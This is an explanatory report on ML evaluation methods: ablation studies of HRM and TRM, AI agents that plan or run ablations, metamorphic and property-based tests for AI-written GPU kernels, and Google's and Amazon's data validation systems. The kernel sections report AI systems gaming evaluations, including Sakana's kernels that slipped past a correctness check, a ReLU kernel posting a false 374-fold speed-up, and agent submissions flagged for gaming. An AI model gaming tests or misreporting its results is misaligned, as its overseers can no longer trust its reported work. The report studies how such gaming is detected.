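Wang and colleagues seem not to have published a formal reply to the ablations, though they told ARC Prize why they used puzzle IDs. In their earlier comparisons, giving the network the worked examples as input did well on larger datasets of this kind, but IDs did much better on ARC's small dataset. Fortune (2025) reported in November that HRM's founders believed the architecture could surpass transformers entirely.

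### The effect of one part, given the others

Write f for a system's score. The ablation effect of part A is

f(full system) − f(full system without A).

This is the value of A with every other part as it stands. It can be very different from A's value in another system. Suppose a system with parts A and B gets these scores:

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| **With A** | 80 | 79 |
| **Without A** | 79 | 60 |

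Removing either A or B lowers the score from 80 to 79, so an ordinary ablation table would make both look useless. Removing both lowers it to 60. This can happen when A and B serve the same purpose, such as preventing overfitting. A adds 1 point if B is present and 19 if it isn't. The interaction is 80 − 79 − 79 + 60 = −18, and it would be zero if the two effects added up.

Measuring the interaction requires the fourth run, with both parts removed. A system with ten parts needs 10 runs to remove each part alone and another 45 to remove each pair. Testing every combination takes 1,024 runs, including the full system. Interactions are also harder to measure. If seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per run, the standard error is 1.4 points for the effect of a single removal and 2 points for an interaction.

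A simplified successor to HRM shows the opposite kind of interaction. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with one small network and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million weights. On a set of very hard Sudokus, a version with 5 million weights solved 87.4%, compared with HRM's 55.0%. She then undid the changes one at a time:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
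| TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's rule for when to stop | 86.1% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer steps | 79.5% |
| Attention instead of a simpler layer | 74.7% |
| Fewer steps per pass | 73.7% |
| HRM's shortcut for calculating weight changes | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The seven losses add up to 79 points, but undoing all seven changes leads roughly back to HRM, which is only 32.4 points below TRM, so the individual losses can't be read as shares of the gain. The largest loss comes from restoring HRM's shortcut, which calculates weight changes from only the last two of the six module updates in a pass. With the shortcut in place, the other six changes together add only about 1.5 points.

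This also limits what ARC Prize's analysis shows. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of its figures, the updates inside each pass raised HRM's score only from 35.7% to 39.0%, but HRM was using the shortcut. In TRM, which trains through the whole sequence of updates, reducing the number of updates lowered the score by 13.7 points. The puzzles were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated updates may help much more in a system that trains on all of them. The hierarchy showed no similar benefit, since one network did better than two.

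Later work supports this. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures on Sudoku. The recurrent ones, with or without a hierarchy, corrected more squares at each step, while the others stayed above 30 wrong squares out of 81. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) found that a substantial part of TRM's score comes from a step outside the network, a majority vote over TRM's answers to many altered copies of each puzzle.

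### Retuning, size and substitutes

Teams usually tune settings such as the learning rate on the full system. If they then remove a part without retuning, the score may drop because the old settings don't suit the changed system, which exaggerates the part's value. An untuned baseline causes the same problem. ARC Prize did not tune its transformer, so the gap of about 5 points probably overstates the benefit of the two modules.

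The transformer had as many weights as HRM but used less computation. Each HRM module has four layers, and a pass makes six module updates, so it runs 24 layers. If the transformer had eight layers of the same kind, HRM did about three times as much computation per pass. Matching that would require either 24 separate layers, which triples the number of weights, or running the eight layers three times, which adds back some of the recurrence being tested. A careful study would report both comparisons.

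The number of weights also depends on whether task embeddings are counted. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes TRM as having 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings". Each embedding is a list of 512 numbers, and there is one for each altered copy of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the embeddings contain about 490 million numbers, although the network uses only one list at a time.

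Removing a part without replacing it can be uninformative. Without the puzzle ID, HRM would have no information about which rule to apply, so its score would collapse. This would show that the network needs some information about the puzzle, but not that an ID is a good way to supply it. It is more useful to replace the ID with the worked examples and compare the scores, as Wang and colleagues say they did. ARC Prize did not repeat that experiment.

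The changed model needs its own training run, as with partial inputs. *LoopVL* (2026), which uses the two-module design in a model for images and text, therefore trains each configuration in its ablation from scratch.

Even a fair substitution may give a result that holds for only one task. Replacing attention with a simpler layer raised TRM's Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4% but lowered its score on large mazes from 85.3% to zero.

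### Can language models plan ablations?

Choosing what to remove requires some understanding of the method. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can make this choice. In one task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. The answer key contains 230 ablations from 83 papers. In the other task, a model reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations. That answer key comes from the reviews of 350 submissions.

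Averaged over both tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations in the answer key, and a third of its proposals matched an ablation in the key. Ten doctoral students tried the first task with one paper each, and their F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Letting models work as agents, with tools for inspecting the paper's files, did not help.

Models were better at suggesting removals than replacements. When the answer was a replacement, they often proposed changing a numerical setting instead. This is a weakness because the decisive test of HRM was a replacement.

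A majority vote of three language models determines whether a proposal matches the answer key. Their agreement with human judges is only moderate (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model could also lose credit for a good idea that the authors never tried, but this seems rare. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 and found that 58 matched the answer key and only 7 others were valuable. A bigger limitation is that the first task measures agreement with the ablations that authors chose to run. If authors prefer ablations that make their method look good, a model that imitates them will get a high score.

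### Running them automatically

*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that carries out ablations as well as planning them. It works on three published programs that predict how a cell's gene activity responds to a change such as switching off a gene. The agent first reproduces the published result, then makes a separate copy of the code for each ablation so that one edit can't affect another. It favours ablations that are likely to change the score a lot and need little computation.

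The agent completed the whole process in 88.9% of attempts, 29.9 percentage points more than human experts. It also identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy, 53.3 points more than a simple rule of thumb. These results are strong, but they cover only three programs from one field.

AblateCell counts a component as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%. In the example with scores of 80, 79, 79 and 60, the threshold would be 4 points, so neither A nor B would count as critical. The answer key uses the same definition, so an agent could score 100% and still miss the interaction between A and B. Rewarding large changes also risks rewarding edits that simply break the program, since those change the score a lot too.

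*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses the case where one design decision depends on another. Suppose an agent adds a new data representation and a new training objective that uses it. The representation may bring no gain alone, and the objective makes no sense without it, so testing each one separately would reject both.

DAGLoop therefore draws a graph of which decisions depend on which. It tests the objective by comparing the system with both the new representation and the new objective to the system with only the new representation. It judges the representation by checking whether it has the property that the objective needs. The agent writes down the expected result before each run and tests decisions together if they work only as a group.

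DAGLoop averaged 0.646 on 36 tasks, which included developing models and making programs run faster. Another agent, Terminus-2, averaged 0.583 with the same language model. The two agents differ in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the dependency graph caused the gain. Showing that would require an ablation of DAGLoop in which the agent tests every decision separately.

DAGLoop would also get the earlier example wrong, but in the opposite direction from AblateCell. A and B don't depend on each other, so it would add each one separately to a baseline that has neither. Each would raise the score from 60 to 79, so DAGLoop would keep both, although either one alone is nearly enough.

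*EvoCast* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that ablates its baseline before trying to improve it. If removing a part changes the result only slightly, the agent records the effect as "weak or unresolved" instead of concluding that the part is useless, which is the right way to read a 1-point loss.

### What a mandatory ablation would catch

A journal or an agent's operator could require an ablation for every part that a paper credits. For HRM, this would have meant putting an ordinary network inside the same outer loop, which would have shown that the loop deserved more of the credit. This rule would catch parts that add nothing to the finished system and gains that come from the training procedure. It would miss leakage and scoring bugs, which can affect the full and reduced systems alike, and it would miss interactions between parts unless it also required removing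 parts together.

A team could easily satisfy the rule without learning anything. It could remove a part that the system obviously can't work without, change a numerical setting, or ablate a minor component and leave the main one alone. It could also run the ablated version with settings that suit only the full system. An agent might list ablations it never ran.

A stricter rule would require the team to name the parts to ablate in advance, starting with those in the paper's abstract. The team would replace each part with the simplest working substitute, tune both versions equally and report every result. A program can check that the runs exist and that the configurations differ only where intended, but someone who knows the field still has to decide whether each substitute is fair.

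Each ablation takes at least one training run, and several if the team uses multiple seeds or retunes. HRM's run on the 100 hidden puzzles, including training, took about nine hours and cost $148.50. At that price, three runs with a transformer would cost about $450. TRM needs about three days on four processors for ARC-AGI, but generally less than 36 hours on one processor for Sudoku. This may be why its ablation table covers only Sudoku.

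## Metamorphic and property-based tests of AI-written GPU code

An ablation compares two versions of a program and assumes that each computes what it should. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published results for which that assumption was false. Its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used language models to write kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make neural networks cheaper to train and run.

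In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested a system that writes GPU kernels on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark that defines each task with code written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. For each task, the system wrote a kernel, checked its output against PyTorch's, and then timed many variants to find a faster one. They reported that 186 of the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those, and that a few were 50 or more times as fast. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted a claim by Sakana AI, the company behind the system, of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

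Outside users ran the kernels and found that some of the speedups weren't real. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana got wildly different results when it timed its code twice, which should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana apologised within days. Its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, said that a flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The score therefore didn't measure the intended computation. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then put the likely improvement at 10% to 100%, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

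### Right answers to bad tasks

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with design faults.

Two of their examples resemble the operations in the original headline claims. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. This only rescales each row, and a kernel that used this shortcut was 51 times as fast as the benchmark's PyTorch code, which did not. The other task ends with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. Here the list had only one number, so its share was always 1, and a kernel that ignored the input and returned a constant was 124 times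 as fast.

Both kernels give the right answer, so they would pass any correctness test. A sanity check on the task catches the second one. Lange and colleagues ran each task on different random inputs and removed it if the output barely changed. To find the first kind of fault, they asked a language model whether the PyTorch code was inefficient. Most removals were based on the model's judgement, so the figure of 1.49 depends heavily on it.

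The new benchmark robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting weights. Some speed-ups didn't hold when the input shape changed. Kernels for two simple operations became slower on shapes that the system hadn't optimised for, while a kernel for a larger block of a network kept its advantage.

### Checking a program without knowing the answer

Programmers normally test a program by running it on an input and comparing the output with the right answer, but machine learning programs often have no right answer to compare with. If a newly written classifier scores 87%, nobody can say whether a correct version would have scored 89%.

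Kernels are an easier case, because the PyTorch code supplies an answer for any input. But two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, so the test has to allow a tolerance. KernelBench accepts an output if

|kernel − PyTorch| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |PyTorch|.

The PyTorch answer can also be wrong. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) recalculated PyTorch's answers at higher precision and found two tasks where the original answer was off by more than the benchmark's tolerance.

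A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output must change when its input changes in a given way. Testers can use it without knowing the correct output, because it compares the program's outputs with each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines the relation over at least two inputs. If the inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another.

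For a linear operation, such as multiplying by a fixed matrix, doubling the input must double the output. Suppose a kernel should compute 3x but computes 3x + 1 by mistake. It turns 2 into 7 and 4 into 13. Since 13 isn't twice 7, the tester can tell that the kernel is wrong without knowing that the right answers were 6 and 12. Because computers store numbers in binary, doubling adds no rounding error unless the values are extremely large or small, so the output of a kernel that always adds in the same order should double exactly.

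A kernel that computes 5x instead of 3x passes this test, and so does one that always returns zero. Catching these errors requires at least one input with a known answer.

For many learning algorithms, reordering the feature columns must leave the predictions unchanged. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives a new patient the diagnosis of the most similar known patient. Suppose one known patient is sick, with measurements (1, 1, 9), another is healthy, with (4, 4, 1), and the new patient has (1, 1, 1). The distances are 8 and about 4.2, so the prediction should be "healthy". If a bug makes the program skip the last column, it calculates distances of 0 and about 4.2 and predicts "sick". When the tester moves the third column to the front, the same buggy program calculates distances of 8 and 3 and predicts "healthy". The changed prediction reveals the bug, even if the tester doesn't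 know which diagnosis is right.

### Many random inputs, odd shapes

In property-based testing, the tester states properties that every output must have, and a program generates many random inputs to look for a violation. The properties can be metamorphic relations or can concern a single output, such as the requirement that the results of a softmax add up to 1.

If a bug affects one input in 100, the chance of finding it with n independent inputs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 inputs and 95% for 300. This assumes the random inputs can trigger the bug, but KernelBench normally draws numbers between 0 and 1, and some bugs never appear on positive numbers.

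*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged at the tested shape. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported speed-up of 374 times. Testing it on fresh random numbers from the same range, or on doubled inputs, wouldn't have exposed the error. Checking that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which is true for any x, would have. With x = 3, a correct kernel gives 3 − 0 = 3, but this one gives 3 − (−3) = 6.

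Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. For a fairer baseline, they also timed PyTorch in a faster mode that many users already turn on. Together these changes lowered the average speed of GPT-5.5's code from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's, which was the best result among the seven models. Most of the drop came from the new baseline. On tasks that chain several operations, the baseline alone lowered the relative speed from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

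The shapes were kept fixed because writing a kernel for one particular shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. That is reasonable if the claim is only about that shape, but a kernel offered as a general replacement for a PyTorch operation has to work on other shapes too.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a faulty softmax kernel. A GPU processes numbers in blocks, so a kernel fills any incomplete block with dummy values. Softmax calculates e^x for each number and divides by the total, so the dummy values should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. The faulty kernel used 0, which adds e⁰ = 1. With three zeros as input and a block of four, each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the outputs add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

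At a width of 256 there is nothing to fill, so the bug disappears. The kernel passed all 10 tests with regular shapes but failed 6 of 10 with deliberately awkward ones. Sarkar's program then reduced the failure to the smallest example it could find, a row of three numbers, which is much easier to debug than a large random one. Across 24 kernels, the program caught all 9 faulty ones and passed all 15 correct ones. The sample is small and Sarkar wrote the bugs, so this shows the method works but not how often language models make such mistakes.

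### A physical limit on speed

A reported time can be impossible whatever the kernel computes. A GPU has to read the input from memory, do the arithmetic and write the output, so

shortest possible time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak operations per second).

Suppose a ReLU kernel processes 100 million 4-byte numbers, reading 0.4 gigabytes and writing 0.4. With an assumed bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, that takes at least 0.27 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.32 milliseconds, a correct kernel can be at most 1.2 times as fast. A speed-up of 374 times would require more than 300 times the available bandwidth, so a program could reject that result without looking at the code.

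The same calculation shows that a 51-fold speed-up is possible for the diagonal matrix kernel. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rescaling the rows moves about 0.13 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.045 milliseconds. A full matrix multiplication needs 137 billion operations, which take 2.7 milliseconds at an assumed 50 trillion a second. Rescaling could therefore be up to about 60 times as fast, so the mistake was in choosing full multiplication as the baseline.

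*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is an NVIDIA benchmark built around such limits. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a set baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. The test program clears the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory, between runs because data left there can make a kernel appear to exceed the main memory's bandwidth. Lin, Modi and colleagues ran an agent on the tasks and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the evaluation.

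The limit is a much weaker check on large programs. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes how NVIDIA calculates these limits, compares them with PyTorch's speed on KernelBench. On average, the limit is 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch for single operations, 21.6 times for short chains of operations and 54.6 times for whole networks. A false speed-up of 20 times would exceed the limit on most single operations but could easily stay within it on a whole network.

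### How many bugs the tests find

Researchers usually measure how well tests catch bugs by planting some, as in the positive controls for duplicate searches. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Xie and colleagues did this in 2011 for metamorphic tests of classifiers. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues did the same for image classifiers in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018). They changed the data in ways that shouldn't affect a correct program, and the survey reports that these tests caught 71% of the planted bugs. Bugs planted through small automatic edits may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes people make.

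Du and colleagues did the largest of these studies on kernels. They planted 10,303 faults in working code for 188 KernelBench tasks and kept 7,384 for which they knew a valid input that exposed the fault. KernelBench's own check, which uses five random inputs, missed 16.9% of those 7,384 faults.

| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus instead of plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
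| Semantic | Ties resolved the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last incomplete block left out | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | One thread doesn't wait for another | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running total kept with too few digits | 78.6% |

The tolerance explains many of the precision faults. In one task, softmax runs over 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025, but the check accepts any error up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Checking that the outputs add up to 1 would catch this error.

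Choosing inputs for the faults they expose helped far more than adding random inputs. With two inputs per task chosen this way, Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults, though this figure is slightly too high because they chose the inputs using the same faults. When they chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, they caught 94.8%, compared with 82.9% for five random inputs.

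These percentages are for planted faults, so they don't measure what share of AI-written kernels are wrong. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 2,638 machine-written kernels from a public collection that had recorded a speed-up for each. Their checks include changing the shape, running the kernel five times to check that the output stays identical, and feeding in infinities and "not a number" values, which mark undefined results such as 0/0. As a positive control, they confirmed that the checks reject 19 deliberately broken kernels and accept a correct one.

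They report that 39.5% of the kernels had errors that would fail at any tolerance. Most of these failures came from a single check, which kernels failed by returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returned an infinity or "not a number". This error can hide a breakdown during training, but many users would never encounter it. Without that check, the failure rate is 8.7%, which is a safer estimate of the share of kernels that were plainly broken.

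### When a correct program fails

A metamorphic relation is useful only if it is true of the algorithm being tested. For example, the relation that reordering the input columns leaves the result unchanged can fail for a decision tree that breaks ties by taking the first column. It also fails for a neural network trained from fixed random starting weights, because each weight belongs to a position. The tester can reorder the weights to match, but has to know to do this. The relation is false for an image classifier that looks at neighbouring pixels, because reordering the pixels destroys the picture.

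Tests that compare training runs also need a tolerance, because training is random. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a tester who wants few false alarms has to ignore differences below about 1.4 points between two runs. A bug that lowers accuracy by one point will usually go unnoticed unless the tester averages many runs or can hold all the random choices constant.

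Harsher inputs can also make correct kernels fail tests. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the rounding error is large relative to the answer. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel adding up 4,096 terms could miss the tolerance when they multiplied such inputs by 300. Their tests using a random input generator modelled on Sarkar's also rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar reported no such false alarms. Du and colleagues had rebuilt the generator from the description in Sarkar's paper, so their version may be at fault. Either way, their remedy of first running every new input on a kernel known to be correct is sensible.

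Tests can't cover every input, so some researchers try to prove that a kernel is correct, but *LARK* (2026) describes gaps in two recent tools. One compares kernels as if computers had unlimited precision and, in its evaluation, checks only the first pair of thread blocks, the groups in which a GPU runs its threads. The other proves that outputs match, but only for simple kernels that calculate each output separately.

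### What gets through, and what the tests cost

Metamorphic and property-based tests catch coding errors that change how outputs relate to inputs, including shortcuts that work only for the tested values or shapes. The speed limit catches impossible timings, whether the error is in the kernel or the timing code. All of these checks miss errors in experimental design. For example, a pipeline that selects features using the test data treats the columns the same in any order, so it passes the reordering test despite the leak. The checks also can't show whether the input data are sound, which requires separate checks.

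Testing a finished kernel requires no training. Sarkar's main run had about 1,440 cases on one consumer graphics card. Compiling can take longer than testing, and Du and colleagues could use thousands of faulty versions only after cutting the time for each from about 200 seconds to 0.084. Tests of a learning algorithm take more compute because each relation needs at least one extra training run, though a small dataset is often enough. Calculating the speed limit for a simple operation takes a few lines of arithmetic. The slowest part is usually working out which relations should hold, which requires someone who understands the algorithm.

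## Data and model validation in Google's production pipelines

Correct code still produces a bad model if the data are wrong. Companies often have this problem because many of their models retrain on new data every day with nobody watching. Suppose a shop uses records collected by another team to predict what customers will buy. If that team starts leaving a column blank, the shop's training code may produce a worse model without reporting an error.

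Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe the system that Google built to catch such faults. They argue that errors in the data can wipe out any benefit from a faster or more accurate algorithm. The system works in four steps:

1. A program summarises existing data and infers a schema, a list of the columns that should be there and the values each one may take.
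2. An engineer reviews the schema and corrects it.
3. The program checks every new batch of data against the schema.
4. If something doesn't fit, the program alerts an engineer, who either repairs the data or updates the schema because the world has changed.

### What a schema catches

A schema might require every record to have an age, a country from a fixed list and a height within some range. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from Google, gives the example that an adult is surely between one and ten feet tall. This check would catch a supplier switching from feet to centimetres, because a height of 175 is far outside the range, but it would miss a switch to metres, because 1.75 is within it. Checking the column's average as well would catch the switch to metres, since the average would fall from about 5.6 to about 1.7.

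An inferred schema also accepts any fault that was in the data it came from. If a tenth of the ages were missing in the first batch, the schema may list age as optional. Breck and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers write down what they expect before they look at the data.

### A drift check

Sometimes every value is allowed but the mix of values has changed. To detect this, a program can compare the share of each category in two batches and take the largest difference,

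d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the old and new batches. In this invented example, the column records which device a customer used:

| Device | Old share | New share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Computer | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Tablet | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The largest change is 0.15, so a threshold of 0.10 raises an alarm. The engineer still has to find out whether customers changed their habits or the phone app stopped sending some of its records. The same check on the label column would show, for instance, a drop from a half to a third in the share of scans labelled "pneumonia".

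An ordinary significance test would be less useful here because production batches are so large. With a million records in each batch, a change in a proportion from 0.500 to 0.502 is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005) but probably too small to justify an alert. In small batches, large differences can arise by chance. If half of all customers use a phone and each batch has only 50 records, the share of phone users will differ by more than 0.10 between two batches over a quarter of the time.

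The threshold also has to suit the column. If a column has 1,000 equally common categories and half of them disappear, the others double from 0.001 to 0.002. No share changes by more than 0.001, so a threshold of 0.10 would miss the loss. Comparing each day only with the day before also misses slow changes, such as a share that moves by 0.02 a day and has moved by 0.20 after ten days. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference batch would catch this change.

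If a dataset has 200 columns and the check on each one raises a false alarm one day in a hundred, the engineer gets about two false alarms a day and will soon stop reading the alarms. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues worked on this problem at a large technology company in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023). Their method improved precision, the share of alarms that are real, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier approach.

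### When training and use see different data

A company often computes the same feature with two different programs. The one that prepares training data may be slow but flexible, so that engineers can experiment, while the one that runs when a customer opens a page has to be fast. If the two give different values, the model learns from one kind of data and makes predictions from another. Engineers call this mismatch training-serving skew.

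A mismatch between training data and live data can easily arise when a team adds a feature. Suppose a shop's model starts using the number of purchases a customer has made. The live system counts purchases as they happen, but the old training records don't contain the number, so the team fills it in from the customer database. If the team uses today's totals, a record from last March will include purchases made since then, which is also leakage.

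The most reliable check is to save a sample of the inputs the live system receives, give each an identifier, and later compare it with the training record for the same event. The values should be identical, so the program can count how many features differ and in how many records. A simpler check compares only summary statistics, such as averages and the share of missing values, but it misses some errors. For example, if the live code attached each customer's history to the next customer on the list, every average would match although nearly every record was wrong.

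Breck and colleagues found that skew had caused production problems for many teams at Google, yet the test for skew was among the least used, partly because the test is difficult to build.

### Random data from the schema

A schema can also help test the training code. Google's system uses property-based testing: it generates random records that obey the schema and runs the code on them. If the code crashes, it relies on something that the schema doesn't guarantee. For example, the code may take the logarithm of a customer's purchases, which fails if the customer has bought nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the schema allows zero, the random data will probably include one and expose the bug. The engineer can then fix the code or, if zero is impossible, tighten the schema.

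Breck and colleagues recommend an even simpler version, which trains the model on random data for a single step. In their experience, this finds many common mistakes in using machine learning libraries, and it takes far less time than a full training run. They also suggest making the model memorise a small training set. This is a positive control, since a network that can't memorise its examples probably has a bug in its training code.

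### Checks before a model is released

Good data don't guarantee a good model, so Google's engineers also test each new model before it replaces the current one. An automatic check can block a release if the new model is too inaccurate or does worse than the current one. The check needs a fixed minimum accuracy because comparing only with the current model would let accuracy slip a little with each release.

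An overall score can hide a serious failure. Breck and colleagues describe a case where overall accuracy rises by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by 50%. If that country supplies one record in a hundred, a fall from 90% to 45% lowers the overall score by only 0.45 percentage points, which small gains elsewhere can outweigh. Developers can detect such failures by scoring the model separately on slices of the data, such as countries, film genres, or frequent and occasional users. A release rule might then require an error below 5% on every slice.

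Error estimates on small slices are noisy. With 200 records and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so an acceptable model could easily fail the rule. If a team checks 50 independent slices and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Small slices therefore need looser limits or more data.

The last check is a limited trial, or canary. Google sends a small share of real traffic to the new model, then increases the share if all goes well or switches back to the previous model if something goes wrong. Such a trial can reveal that the live servers can't load the model, which may happen when engineers update the training software before the serving software.

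Test scores also have to predict what the company cares about, such as whether customers are happy. To check this, Breck and colleagues suggest giving some users a deliberately worsened model. If the test score drops but the users' behaviour doesn't change, a better test score may not matter much either.

### The ML Test Score

These checks are among 28 tests that Breck and colleagues combined into a rubric. It has four sections of seven tests each, covering the data, the model, the infrastructure and monitoring after release. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

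| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a production system |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but reliability may have serious holes |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass, which may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing, suitable for critical systems |
| Above 5 | Exceptional |

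A team that automates five data tests, four model tests, three infrastructure tests and one monitoring test scores 1, the lowest of its four section totals. A sixth data test would leave the score unchanged, but a second monitoring test would double it. This rule prevents teams from raising their score by adding tests only in the easiest sections, but they can still choose the easiest tests within each section. All tests are worth the same, so subscribing to announcements from the teams that supply the data earns as much as checking for skew.

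Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and published the average score for each test. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams, although at least half the teams had done some work towards most of the tests. Few teams tested the pipeline from end to end, and those that did often left out training. Canary releases were common, mostly where the existing release software made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it never wanted to do another.

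Some teams found gaps during the interviews. One discovered that a thousand-line file that created its input features had no tests. Another realised that it would not notice if its worldwide service gave poor predictions in a single country.

These results come from one company that already took testing seriously, so teams elsewhere may well test less. There is also little evidence that a higher score means fewer failures. Breck and colleagues set the categories by looking at Google's own systems and say that the scores agreed with people's general impressions of those systems.

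### Deequ and its declared constraints

Amazon's Deequ takes a slightly different approach. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a way to write "unit tests" for data. The user declares what should be true of the data, and Deequ works out which statistics it needs and calculates many of them in a single pass.

Their example is a film-streaming company that logs what people watch. The user declares that no customer ID may be missing, that viewing must start before it ends, and that the log can't contain more titles than the company offers. In the sample output, one constraint fails because only 83.3% of the records have a valid value in a column that should contain only "hi" or "lo".

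Deequ can also track the size of each batch over time, which lets a team notice when part of its data has silently gone missing. In the same example, it gives a warning if the size is more than three standard deviations from the average and an error if it is more than four. If daily batches average 1,000,000 records with a standard deviation of 20,000, a batch of 930,000 would trigger a warning and one of 910,000 an error.

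In practice, the two systems are more similar than they sound. Deequ can suggest constraints from the data, much as Google's system infers a schema, and both rely on a person to correct the result. Both can also miss values that are valid but wrong. For example, an ordinary constraint on allowed colours won't catch a red product recorded as blue.

Google now maintains its tools but has largely stopped extending them. TensorFlow Data Validation is its open-source library for data checks, and piwheels' *tensorflow-data-validation* page dates version 1.17.0 to June 2025, eight months after the previous release. In March 2026, Kuppala and Witcher (2026), in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, announced that Google would limit its work on this library and on TFX, the wider pipeline platform, to security and bug fixes, compatibility updates and outside contributions. PyPI's *TFX* page lists version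 1.21.0 of each alongside TensorFlow 2.21, so both still work with current software.

Deequ is more active. The release notes collected by ecosyste.ms show its developers adding support for DQDL, a separate language for writing data rules. SourceForge (2026) lists version 2.0.16, dated 30 March 2026, and Sonatype's *deequ* page lists a later version, 3.0.3.

### What carries over to research

Researchers can use most of the data checks unchanged. A schema catches missing values and many wrong units, a drift check catches changed label shares, and counting the records after every step catches records dropped without an error. If a paper reports training on 10,000 images and the program loads only 9,200, one line of code can stop the run. A research dataset usually has no earlier batches to compare it with, but the team can compare the dataset with its published description, or the training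 set with the test set.

Other checks assume a stable task and an earlier model. In research, the columns and even the question may change daily, so a strict schema would mostly flag changes the team made on purpose. A new project may also have no earlier model to compare with. Breck and colleagues also recommend using a very simple model as a baseline, which works anywhere.

Research on a fixed dataset also has no live inputs to compare with the training records. In production, this comparison reveals when a feature contains information from the future. Without it, the same leak can go unnoticed for years.

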